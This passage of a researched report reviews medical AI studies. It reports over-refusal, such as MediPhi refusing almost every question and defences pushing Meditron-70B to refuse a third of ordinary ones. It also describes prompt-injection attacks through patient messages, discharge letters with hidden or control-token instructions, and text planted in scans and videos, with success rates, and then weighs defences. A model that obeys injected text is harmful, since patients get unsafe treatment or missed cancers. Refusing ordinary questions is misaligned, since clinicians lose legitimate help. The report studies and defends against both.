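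| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6 | 30.6 | 59.4 | 31.7 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 49.7 | 22.2 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 71.1 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 18.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model when given only the questions but one of the easiest to mislead, so a hospital cannot infer from a model's exam scores how well it resists false claims. More reasoning slightly lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised it from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

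The most effective falsehoods looked like clinical rules. Invented exceptions, such as a contraindication that does not exist, succeeded 64.1% of the time, and false numerical thresholds succeeded 60.9% of the time. The mistyped metformin limit is a false numerical threshold. Irrelevant details presented as important clues succeeded only 20.9% of the time.

Models followed false claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline, a discharge note or a senior doctor, 69.5% of the time. They followed claims with no stated source almost as often, at 65.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed these more often than claims attributed to an authority. When claims were attributed to the patient, the rate was only 18.5%. Some of this gap may come from the wording. A sentence reporting that a patient believes something can be true even when the belief is false, so a model can accept the sentence without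 changing its answer.

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 answers that models gave after receiving a false claim. The panel judged that 38.2% of the answers were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. That figure comes from a sample made up mostly of wrong answers. At least 84% were incorrect, compared with about 57% of the same three models' answers across the whole benchmark.

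The panel also found that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84.3% of the cases and that the planted claim was clearly false in only 73.0%, so some of the changed answers may be defensible. But the share of seriously harmful answers rose to 44.6% when the researchers counted only cases where the planted claim was clearly false, so unclear falsehoods do not explain the harm.

The test is artificial mainly because it is multiple choice. The model had to pick an option, whereas in practice it could reply that the protocol looks wrong and that someone should check it.

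### What true and false claims together suggest for retrieval

When the models saw the full set of true and false sentences, the attack success rate fell to 18.7%. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, but individual answers changed. Out of 100 questions, an average model answered about 71 correctly on its own. With the full set, it got about 13 of those wrong and corrected a similar number of its earlier errors.

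A retrieval tool that gives the model only the highest-ranked passage recreates the more dangerous condition whenever that passage is false. A safer design would retrieve passages from several independent sources, counting copies of the same guideline as one source, and look for evidence on competing answers, not just the model's initial one. In the metformin case, such a tool might find both the hospital's mistyped table and the manufacturer's product information, and could then flag that the two doses differ.

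The experiment doesn't show that supplying more passages is enough. The full set always included the true sentence and only one sentence supporting each wrong option, whereas a real search could return three copies of an error and no correct passage. The full set also added the truth and introduced competing false claims at the same time. Zhou and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the gain could come from either. A weak model may also be unable to use the correct evidence. MedGemma still abandoned 52.0% of its correct answers when given the true sentence.

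A smaller experiment more directly supports checking other sources. Zhou and colleagues let two Gemini models search the web on the benchmark's 93 hardest questions. Without search, one false claim misled Gemini 3.1 Pro on 22 of the 27 questions it had answered correctly. With search, the claim misled it on 5 of 31. The weaker Flash-Lite model was misled on 18 of 23 without search and 11 of 27 with it. The samples are small, but independent evidence seems to help most when the model is good at judging between conflicting claims.

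### Invented tests and false discharge advice

The false information can also be in the patient's case itself. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) used 300 simulated cases, checked by physicians, that each contained one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. Two examples are a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*).

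The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across six models and different prompts. A cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next token each time, made no significant difference, so random variation was not the main cause of the hallucinations.

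The caution seems to have worked better here than the sceptical prompt did on MedCounterFact. This may be because a single strange term stands out in an otherwise normal case, whereas the altered trial reports were consistent with one another. But Omar and colleagues put an invented detail in every case, so they could not measure whether the caution also made models doubt real but rare tests.

The hallucination rate also doesn't measure harm. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object that such rates treat every unsupported statement alike, although an invented protocol could lead a clinician to act differently than an invented citation would. A model makes an error if it explains what "serum neurostatin" measures, and a worse one if it changes a treatment because of the result.

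Omar and several of the same colleagues published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an account of the study, they ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models. The false claims came from simulated cases, health myths from online forums, and real hospital discharge notes in which physicians had inserted one false recommendation. In the basic prompt, they asked the model to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information.

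Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that how a claim is written influences these models more than whether it is correct.

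The comparison between discharge notes and Reddit does not establish this, because the two sets contained different claims. Popular health myths may be easier to spot because many websites debunk them, while the physicians' false recommendations were new. The researchers tested this better by presenting the same claims with different supporting arguments. Acceptance fell by nearly 20 percentage points when the prompt added that many people supported the claim, and rose when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it.

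*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Size made little difference on MedCounterFact, possibly because the tasks differed. Larger models have more medical knowledge, which helps when the task is to find errors, but the MedCounterFact task was to report what a set of trials had found. Chen and colleagues saw a similar gap with Tylenol and acetaminophen, where models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it to question the request.

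A *Lancet* commentary, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *Large language models and misinformation*, notes that the medically fine-tuned models did consistently worse than the general ones. Dennstädt points out that one medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

The discharge notes are the most realistic material in these four studies, but the instruction to look for falsehoods is unrealistic. Clinicians who ask a model to summarize a note don't usually ask it to check whether the note's advice is true. Models could therefore pass on false advice more than 46.1% of the time in ordinary summaries.

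### When a model should distrust its sources

Mo and colleagues argue that models should question improbable evidence, just as a doctor would suspect a trial report in which mustard gas prevented HIV transmission. Models often have the knowledge to do so. In MedMisBench, every successful attack was on a question that the model had just answered correctly, so keeping that answer would have been safer for the patient.

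A model cannot tell on its own which of its disagreements with a source are justified. If it overrules its sources whenever it disagrees, it brings back the errors that retrieval should prevent. On the expert-level questions in MedMisBench, GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 56.5% without added text and 69.0% with the full set of true and false sentences. It would have lost that gain if it had ignored the added text.

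Distrust could also lead a model to reject new evidence. A model trained mostly on text from before 2016 would have learned that metformin is unsafe at an eGFR of 38, and might treat the correct 1,000 mg limit as a dangerous mistake. It also cannot reject every study that reports a benefit from a poison, because doctors treat one form of leukaemia with arsenic trioxide, and British hospitals give heroin, under the name diamorphine, for severe pain.

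General warnings can also make a model less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added medical context might be false, the attack success rate fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on questions with no false claim fell from 85.3% to 81.5%. The other two models' accuracy on those questions changed by two points or less.

These objections are convincing against a model that silently replaces a source's claim with its own view, but much weaker against one that reports the claim and flags any conflict with other evidence. Such a warning may prevent an injury if the source is wrong, and takes the reader only a minute to check if the source is right. Too many warnings would teach clinicians to ignore them, so the model should reserve them for conflicts that could change treatment.

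How a model should handle a doubtful source also depends on the task. A researcher who asks what a set of trials found needs an accurate report that includes the implausible results and flags them as suspect. A patient who asks what to take needs safe advice, so the model should not recommend a treatment based on one source that contradicts well-established knowledge.

Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the text they are given, and they do not propose a rule for every case. They argue that prompts alone will not solve the problem and that developers probably need to address it in training. That training would need examples in which the source is right and the model's first answer is wrong, as well as the reverse. Otherwise the model would learn to prefer its own answer.

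In the metformin case, a good response would show the doctor the 3,000 mg entry, point out that the product information gives 1,000 mg for this level of kidney function, and advise checking with the pharmacy before prescribing. It would also give the pharmacist a reason to correct the table.

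## How injected text reaches clinical models and how often it succeeds

The 3,000 mg error in the metformin table could also be deliberate. Someone who wanted to harm the hospital's patients could enter the same figure, or add an instruction telling the model to recommend the higher dose. In both cases, they would first need a way to get their text into the model's input.

### Routes into the model

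| Route | What the attacker must control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own message | Only an account, if the attacker is the user; otherwise, text that the user will copy in | A patient pastes in a paragraph from a website |
| Software between the user and the model | A browser extension, plug-in or server that handles the messages | An extension adds text to each question before sending it |
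| A referral letter or patient message | A document that staff or software will file in the record | A letter from another clinic contains hidden text |
| A retrieved document | A file or web page that the system searches | Someone edits a guideline in the collection |
| A medical image | The picture or its file at any point before the model receives it | A scan arrives with words in one corner |

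These routes require very different levels of access. A patient can simply message a clinic, but changing the hospital's dose table takes a staff login or a break-in. If the tool searches the open web, the attacker only has to publish a page that ranks well. *Why Trust Your Agent?* notes that retrieval gives attackers many more opportunities for injection, because they can bias what the model retrieves by subtly changing a document's meaning.

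Images often come from outside the hospital. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes external radiologists sending scans on unprotected discs or through servers with varying security. The hospital may then send the scans to an outside company that runs the model, which gives an attacker another opportunity to inject text.

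Users who attack a system through their own messages usually want something other than bad advice for themselves, such as private patient data. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a poorly secured model that reveals which patients have HIV. An intruder who can edit a clinic's system prompt can affect every conversation, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tests attacks of this kind. In systems that combine several models, injected text can also spread from one model to the next.

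### Altered messages in simulated consultations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, Lee, Jun and colleagues tested what happens when software alters a patient's message before it reaches the model. They used three lightweight models, which are smaller and cheaper than a company's best. The thalidomide example that Hauke and colleagues cite comes from this study.

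The researchers wrote 12 scenarios. In five, the attacker promoted red ginseng, a herbal remedy, to patients with conditions such as diabetes, cancer or rectal bleeding. Four involved the opioid oxycodone, promoted for coughs, headache or toothache. Another involved a different opioid, meperidine, promoted to a patient whose antidepressant makes it dangerous. In the last two, the attacker promoted thalidomide and methotrexate, which can both cause severe birth defects, to pregnant patients.

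Each conversation had six turns: the complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety, and follow-up advice. At the third turn, a program added the attacker's text to the patient's message. For the less dangerous treatments, this text used the patient's details to make the treatment sound reasonable. For the most dangerous ones, it cited invented research or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model recommended an unsafe treatment at the fourth turn.

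The team ran each scenario three times per model with the added text and three times without it, which gave 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4, attacked | Unsafe advice at turn 6, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

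Only 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%) contained unsafe advice at turn 4, so the injected text clearly caused most of the failures. The advice often persisted at turn 6, even after the conversation had turned to safety. The attack doesn't account for all of this later advice, because in the oxycodone scenarios 10 of 36 controls also contained mildly inappropriate recommendations at turn 6, compared with 18 of 36 attacked conversations.

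The attacks succeeded in all 45 ginseng conversations, out of 108 attacked conversations in total. They also succeeded in 57 of the other 63 (90%), so the milder ginseng scenarios do not explain the high overall success rate. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it in all six. The paper reports success rates of 91.7% for the most harmful group of scenarios and 93.3% for the next most harmful, but its list of scenarios implies that these two figures are swapped.

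### Five runs on each flagship model

In October 2025 the team tried a refined attack on the most capable models that three companies then offered to the public. They used only the scenario of a pregnant patient with nausea, and a program in the browser added the attacker's text to her first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. No model recommended it in any of its five control runs.

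In its one safe run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially used the injected content and then corrected itself. The results show that capable models could fail in a very dangerous case, but they give only a rough estimate of how often. Five successful attacks in five independent runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%, and four in five with a rate as low as about 28%. Flagship and lightweight models faced different attacks, so the test cannot show which group resists better.

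The developers of all six models have since released replacements. The 94.4% figure applies to inexpensive models from 2024 and early 2025, and a clinic that still runs one of them to save money should take it seriously.

The choice of route also limits what the study can show. An attacker who can alter messages in a patient's browser could also rewrite the model's answer on the screen, which no improvement to the model would prevent. Injection still saves the attacker some work, because the model can then answer follow-up questions in support of the false advice.

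Lee, Jun and colleagues argue that similar text could reach a model through a web search or a patient's record, but they did not test those routes. Their results may overstate the success of attacks through documents, because the added text was part of the patient's own message, which has more authority than a quoted document. The failures also show weak refusals, since a model should not recommend thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, whoever asks.

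### Hidden instructions in discharge letters

Hauke and colleagues tested the document route with 50 hospital discharge letters and Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. Besides the experiment where hidden text made the model leave out diagnoses, they ran one where the text steered it towards recommending nifedipine, a common blood pressure drug. The model never recommended nifedipine for the unaltered letters.

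When the hidden text used ordinary language, the model recommended nifedipine in 35 of 50 answers. In 30 answers it cited an "institutional prescribing note" as the reason, which could alert a careful reader. A second version of the text used control tokens, the markers that software uses to structure a model's input. With this version, the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers, listing it among similar drugs, and never mentioned an instruction. A reader would have little reason to suspect such an answer, because nifedipine is a normal treatment for high blood pressure.

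The researchers also put the instructions in 19 medical images. The version in ordinary language succeeded in 18 images and the version with control tokens in nine, so an attack that succeeds every time in a letter may succeed much less often in an image.

### Missed cancers on scans and photographs

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested whether planted text could make four vision-language models, which read both images and text, overlook cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photographs. They asked each model to describe the image and list any abnormalities, repeating each request three times. The attacks placed an instruction to report a healthy organ in the prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

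A physician judged whether each answer missed the cancer.

| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The team defined the attack success rate as the rise in the share of missed cancers. For GPT-4o, that share rose from 22% to 89%, giving an attack success rate of 67%. The team did not count an answer as harmful if the model refused to give false information or disclosed that it had ignored abnormalities as instructed.

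A model that already misses many cancers cannot score very high on this measure. Reka Core missed 41% without an attack, so its attack success rate could not exceed 59%. It scored 51%, well below GPT-4o's 67%. But the attack made each model miss about 86% of the cancers it would otherwise have found, assuming it did not also help either model find cancers it had missed without the attack.

The effect of hiding the text varied by model. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text, so a defence that relies on a radiologist noticing the words would fail for these models. Low contrast reduced the share of cancers missed from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because these models could not read the text reliably. Text in the preceding image was less harmful overall.

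In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) ran a similar test with 18 cancer cases and included the medical model MedGemma. Attacks succeeded 38% of the time on MedGemma, 48% on Claude Sonnet 4, 57% on GPT-5 and 69% on Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers suggest that medical training makes a model more resistant.

The evidence for that is thin. The test included only one medical model, MedGemma, and did not compare it with the general model it came from. The published abstract also doesn't define a successful attack. If the measure was the rise in missed cancers, MedGemma could have scored well partly because it missed more cancers than the other models without an attack.

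MedGemma did much worse against attacks that made small changes to the image's pixels without adding text. These attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time when the researchers designed the changes using MedGemma's parameters, which are public. Changes designed on other models succeeded 37% of the time on MedGemma, 44% on GPT-5 and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4. A model that resists planted text may therefore still be vulnerable to altered pixels.

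### False status messages in surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. The eight tasks included detecting bleeding, finding polyps and noticing a surgical sponge still inside the abdomen. The researchers either added a false statement to the prompt or put a false message, made to look like the output of another detection system, in the corner of the video. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

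| Model | No attack | False statement in prompt | Message in first frame only | Message throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 39 | 16 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 24 |

Messages that stayed on the screen longer reduced accuracy more, but even a message shown for a single frame lowered it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant and sometimes produced a warning that the message did not match the video.

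The team studied bleeding in more detail, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A message reporting bleeding could also cause false alarms, and it cut Qwen's accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. The researchers then disguised a false message as a readout from surgical equipment. o4-mini-high detected bleeding 80% of the time without a message and 50% of the time with either the obvious message or the disguised one. The disguised message was much less effective against the two Gemini models, which still detected bleeding at least 90% of the time.

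The researchers also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering. The false message made these assessments less accurate, especially of flow and quantity. The researchers conclude that the message changes how a model perceives the scene, not just its final answer. That is possible, but a model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the model could have written them to fit the false message. Reasoning in steps helped Qwen resist the attack but made o4-mini-high more vulnerable.

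Many of these messages give a false finding rather than an instruction, and the model relies on it over the video, as the models in MedMisBench relied on a false sentence over their own knowledge. To insert such a message, an attacker would have to control the connection between the camera and the model, and could then also replace the video. Ten clips per task are too few to give precise rates for individual tasks.

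### Tests on newer models

In *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in April 2026 through the companies' ordinary web interfaces. They used 52 magnified skin images, half showing melanomas and half benign moles. They planted a single word, always the opposite of the true diagnosis, in small type in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the picture), or in both.

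Accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2%. Where the words were placed made almost no difference, even though a person looking at the picture cannot see words in the metadata. On average, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. Asking again did not expose the problem either, because the models repeated the same wrong answer 98–100% of the time.

Newer models are therefore not immune, but this test makes an attack look as strong as possible. Güler and colleagues call it a worst case, since the attacker must know the true diagnosis to plant its opposite. The models also had to choose between two answers in a fixed format, so they could not add a warning. They were poor at the task even without an attack. Guessing would be right half the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. A model that can barely interpret an image may rely more on a label, so the test is weak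 evidence about models that can read the image well.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) tested two small open-weight models on 344 skin photographs in *Coupled or Independent?*. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cancers and on other lesions. Faint text that contradicted the diagnosis reduced balanced accuracy from 74% to 38%. Blurring or compressing the photographs reduced it only to 66%, which suggests that the meaning of the text mattered more than the damage to the picture.

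The researchers then gave the models a tool that retrieves similar photographs with known diagnoses. This slightly improved results on unaltered photographs, but balanced accuracy on altered ones fell to between 25% and 27%. The planted text also distorted the search, so the tool often returned cases that supported the wrong answer.

The size of the text affected the search. Cropping each photograph to the lesion first removed any text in the margin but kept text on the lesion large enough for the search tool to read. Shrinking the whole photograph instead made the text too small to influence the search much. A hospital could change its exposure to an attack by reordering these two routine steps, without noticing any difference on ordinary images.

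### Labels that nobody planted as an attack

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how often people attack such systems. But misleading text can also get into medical images by accident, since pathologists routinely write on glass slides. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues checked at least 100 randomly selected cases at each of five German institutions. On average, 18% of slides had pen marks, and about two-thirds of those had readable text. The study was published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, a Dresden research centre that helped lead it.

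Researchers added handwritten labels to images of 42 slides and asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o about the tumour's stage, its spread to lymph nodes or its mutations. All three models scored 0% with false labels. With correct labels, the Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%. When the logo of an invented cancer centre named the wrong type of cancer, the models identified the tumour's origin correctly at most 9% of the time.

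Most labels in a working laboratory are probably correct, so a model that copies them will usually be right. A hospital may mistake this for an ability to read the tissue. A model without that ability can score close to 100% on labelled slides, then fail when a label is missing or wrong. An evaluation should therefore include the same slides with the labels removed.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

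| Study | What its main figure measures | How it treats errors that occur without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Jun and colleagues | Attacked conversations with unsafe advice | Reports them separately, as controls |
| Hauke and colleagues | Answers that recommend the planted drug | None occurred |
| Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues | Rise in the share of cancers missed | Subtracts them |
| Zhang, Qadir and colleagues | Correct answers that remain under attack | Counts them as errors |
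| Güler and colleagues | Correct answers that remain when the planted word is always wrong | Counts them as errors |

The same result can give very different attack success rates, depending on how they are calculated. In the surgical study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% when a false message appeared throughout the video. The success rate is 50% if every wrong answer under attack counts, which is how the *JAMA Network Open* study counts unsafe advice. It is 30% if the errors made without an attack are subtracted, as in the oncology study. Sakib and colleagues consider only the cases a model first got right. Their method would give about 38%, if every new error repeated the attacker's claim and the attack corrected no earlier errors.

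Successful injections also vary in severity. In these studies, one led a model to recommend ginseng for high blood pressure, and another led a model to miss a cancer. In *MPIB*, Lee and colleagues compared injection through the user's message with injection through retrieved documents and found that a larger share of the failures caused by documents were only moderately severe.

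## Prompts, filters and training against injection

There are three types of defence against prompt injection. Prompts can mark or rank the sources of text, filters can detect or rewrite suspicious text before the model reads it, and training can teach a model to follow only trusted instructions.

Most of these defences are meant to stop injected commands, and they protect much less well against persuasive injections, which present a false claim as a credible opinion. For example, someone could tamper with a letter in the record of the pregnant woman who asked about lisinopril. The added text could command the assistant to call the drug safe, or it could read like an obstetrician's opinion that she can continue taking it.

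### Marking and ranking text in the prompt

The easiest defence is to add words or symbols to the prompt. Developers can put delimiters, such as a pair of tags, around the letter and state in the system prompt that everything between them is data. *PISmith* (2026), a study that trains a model to attack such defences, describes two other methods. An "instructional" defence places a warning before the letter to ignore any instructions in it. A "sandwich" defence repeats the user's request after the letter, so that the planted command is not the last thing the model reads.

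The model may ignore these additions, just as it may ignore refusal rules in a system prompt. In tests on AI agents in *PromptArmor* (2025), attacks still succeeded 51.51% of the time despite delimiters. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that prompt defences rely on the same model the attacker tries to mislead.

The system prompt can also rank the clinic's instructions first, the woman's question second and retrieved text last. Under this ranking, the model should ignore the planted command because it conflicts with the clinic's instructions. The ranking doesn't help against the false opinion, which doesn't conflict with any instruction.

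### Filters that detect or rewrite text

A filter checks a letter or other document before the main model processes it. Some filters are classifiers, such as PromptGuard, a small model that Meta fine-tuned to detect injections in text. Clinical notes are hard to classify because they contain many legitimate instructions, such as to stop a drug or repeat a blood test.

DataSentinel, from 2025, uses a detector that is deliberately easy to hijack. The software gives the detector a trivial task, such as repeating a secret code, and then shows it the letter being checked. If the detector fails to repeat the code, the letter probably contains a command that distracted it. To train the detector, the developers search for planted text that would mislead the main model without disturbing the detector, then adjust the detector to catch that text. A false clinical opinion would probably pass this test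 because it contains no command for the detector to follow.

PromptArmor uses a separate general-purpose model to find injected text, deletes what the model finds and passes on the rest of the letter. With GPT-4.1 as the checking model, it missed 0.13% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless inputs. DataSentinel missed 48.78% of injections in the same tests. With the older GPT-3.5, PromptArmor missed 15.74% and wrongly flagged 11.24%. A hospital that runs a small checking model on its own computers to keep patient data in-house may therefore get a much weaker filter.

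Deleting only the planted text also lets the system continue with its task. With o4-mini as the checker, agents under attack completed 76% of their users' tasks, compared with 64% without a defence. These were general tasks, and PromptArmor did less well at protecting groups of medical models. Sakib and colleagues found that 10% to 24% of attacks on those groups still succeeded.

### What an alert means when attacks are rare

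Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if very few notes contain an attack. Suppose that 1 note in 10,000 contains injected text, and that a detector misses 1.4% of injected notes and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. All three numbers are assumptions, and the prevalence is the least certain because nobody has measured how common injected notes are in real records.

Among 10,000 notes, the detector will almost certainly flag the injected one. It will also flag about 50 of the 9,999 harmless notes. The general formula is:

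*share of alerts that are real* = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is the share of notes with injected text, *m* is the share of those notes the detector misses, and *f* is the share of harmless notes it flags. With the numbers above, the result is 0.0000986 ÷ (0.0000986 + 0.0049995), so about 1 alert in 52 is for a note that contains injected text.

Catching more attacks would hardly change this, since the detector already catches nearly all of them. Halving the false-flag rate to 0.25% would make about 1 alert in 26 real. Prevalence matters even more. At the original 0.5% rate, two-thirds of alerts would be real if 1 note in 100 were injected. In a test set where half the notes were injected, more than 99% of alerts would be real. A detector that does very well in a published test can therefore still produce mostly false alarms in a hospital.

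Such a detector may still be worth using. If a nurse needs two minutes to check an alert, finding one real attack takes less than two hours, though she may stop looking carefully after dozens of false alarms. False alarms do more harm if the software acts on alerts automatically. Withholding every flagged note would hide 50 harmless notes from the model for each injected one, and one of those 50 might record a penicillin allergy. Deleting only the flagged passage removes less information, but that passage could be a genuine instruction to stop lisinopril.

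### Training a model to follow trusted instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Real operating systems restrict what less trusted programs can do, and the researchers proposed similar privilege levels for instructions, like the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts between three levels of instructions. The paper extends this method to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is. For example, letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules counts as worse than a violation lower in the hierarchy.

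StruQ, also from 2024, combines training with a change to the software. The software puts the request and the data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any copies of the markers from the data so that an attacker cannot fake the boundary. The developers also train the model on examples in which the data contains a command and the correct response ignores it. Deleting the markers should help against attacks like the one by Hauke and colleagues that used control tokens to make a model recommend nifedipine every time. It would not remove the version they wrote in ordinary language, which the model's training would have to stop.

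SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, trains a model on pairs of responses. For a tampered letter about lisinopril, the preferred response would answer the woman's question and the rejected response would obey the planted command. Training raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Meta has released open-weight models trained this way, called Meta-SecAlign. However, Sakib and colleagues found that this training barely reduced attack success in groups of medical models and made them less accurate.

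Neither method protects against the fake obstetrician's opinion, because it contains no command for the model to ignore. Developers would need to add examples of false evidence to the training, as Mo and colleagues suggest. AgentArmor also argues that fine-tuned defences are tied to particular tasks and generalize poorly, so a model trained to ignore commands in emails might not ignore them in discharge letters.

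### The Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark

Lee and colleagues built *MPIB*, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, to test defences on medical questions. It contains 9,697 items, of which 1,226 are attacks.

| Type of item | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary medical questions | 2,734 |
| Borderline questions, such as ones with key details obscured | 5,737 |
| Attacks in the user's message | 644 |
| Attacks in a retrieved document | 582 |

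The direct attacks are based on medical exam questions and use six patterns, such as false urgency or a claim to be a professional who can override safety rules. The document attacks are based on questions about published research and use ten patterns, including invented citations, slightly raised doses and old findings presented as new. Many of the document attacks are therefore persuasive injections. Two physicians rated the plausibility of a sample of 100 generated passages at an average of 4.19 out of 5.

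The team tested 13 open-weight models, seven general and six medical, in five settings:

- **No defence.**
- **Stricter system prompt**, which ranks the system's instructions above retrieved text.
- **Input guard**, in which a small model rewrites the user's message to keep the clinical question and remove the attacker's commands.
- **Context sanitizer**, in which a small model removes commands from retrieved documents.
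- **Combined defence**, which uses the guard and the sanitizer together and cleans documents more or less aggressively depending on the guard's assessment.

The benchmark compares only prompts and filters, because none of these settings involves training the tested model to resist injection. The table gives results for three models as percentages. Severe harm is measured by the clinical harm event rate (CHER), and the over-refusal rate is measured on the ordinary questions.

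| Model and measure | No defence | Stricter prompt | Input guard | Context sanitizer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B: severe harm, direct attack | 65.7 | 67.2 | 50.7 | 65.7 | 56.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B: severe harm, document attack | 7.8 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B: over-refusal | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B: severe harm, direct attack | 86.6 | 91.0 | 68.7 | 86.6 | 74.6 |
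| Llama-3.1-70B: severe harm, document attack | 37.5 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B: over-refusal | 7.1 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Meditron-70B: severe harm, direct attack | 94.0 | 98.5 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 98.5 |
| Meditron-70B: severe harm, document attack | 53.1 | 48.4 | 45.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 |
| Meditron-70B: over-refusal | 16.0 | 33.3 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 33.6 |

The input guard had the most consistent effect. It reduced severe harm from direct attacks in all 13 models, by an average of about 11 percentage points. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the rate fell from 65.7% to 50.7%, with almost no change in over-refusal. But 50.7% was the lowest rate of severe harm from direct attacks that any model reached with any defence.

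With the stricter prompt, severe harm under direct attack fell in seven models and rose in six. A hospital that added such a prompt without testing it could therefore make its system less safe.

For Meditron-70B, the combined defence cut severe harm from document attacks from 53.1% to 37.5%, but over-refusal rose from 16.0% to 33.6%. In a clinic, the model would then refuse about a third of ordinary questions, even if no attack ever occurred. The context sanitizer alone reduced severe harm to 42.2% and left over-refusal at 16.0%, but by design it could not affect the over-refusal measure. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often the sanitizer would damage a harmless document.

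A guard can also remove information the model needs. The researchers found 14 cases in which Llama-3.1-8B answered safely without a defence but harmfully with the guard. The guard's rewriting had removed the clinical details but kept the planted command.

The filters in these tests ran on a model with only 7 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues describe them as a diagnostic tool, not as guardrails for real use. A stronger checking model might do better, as it did for PromptArmor.

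### Why severe harm and attack success can move separately

The formula for CHER counts the attacked answers whose severity grade reaches a threshold *k*:

*CHER*ₖ = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ 1[*severity*ᵢ ≥ *k*]

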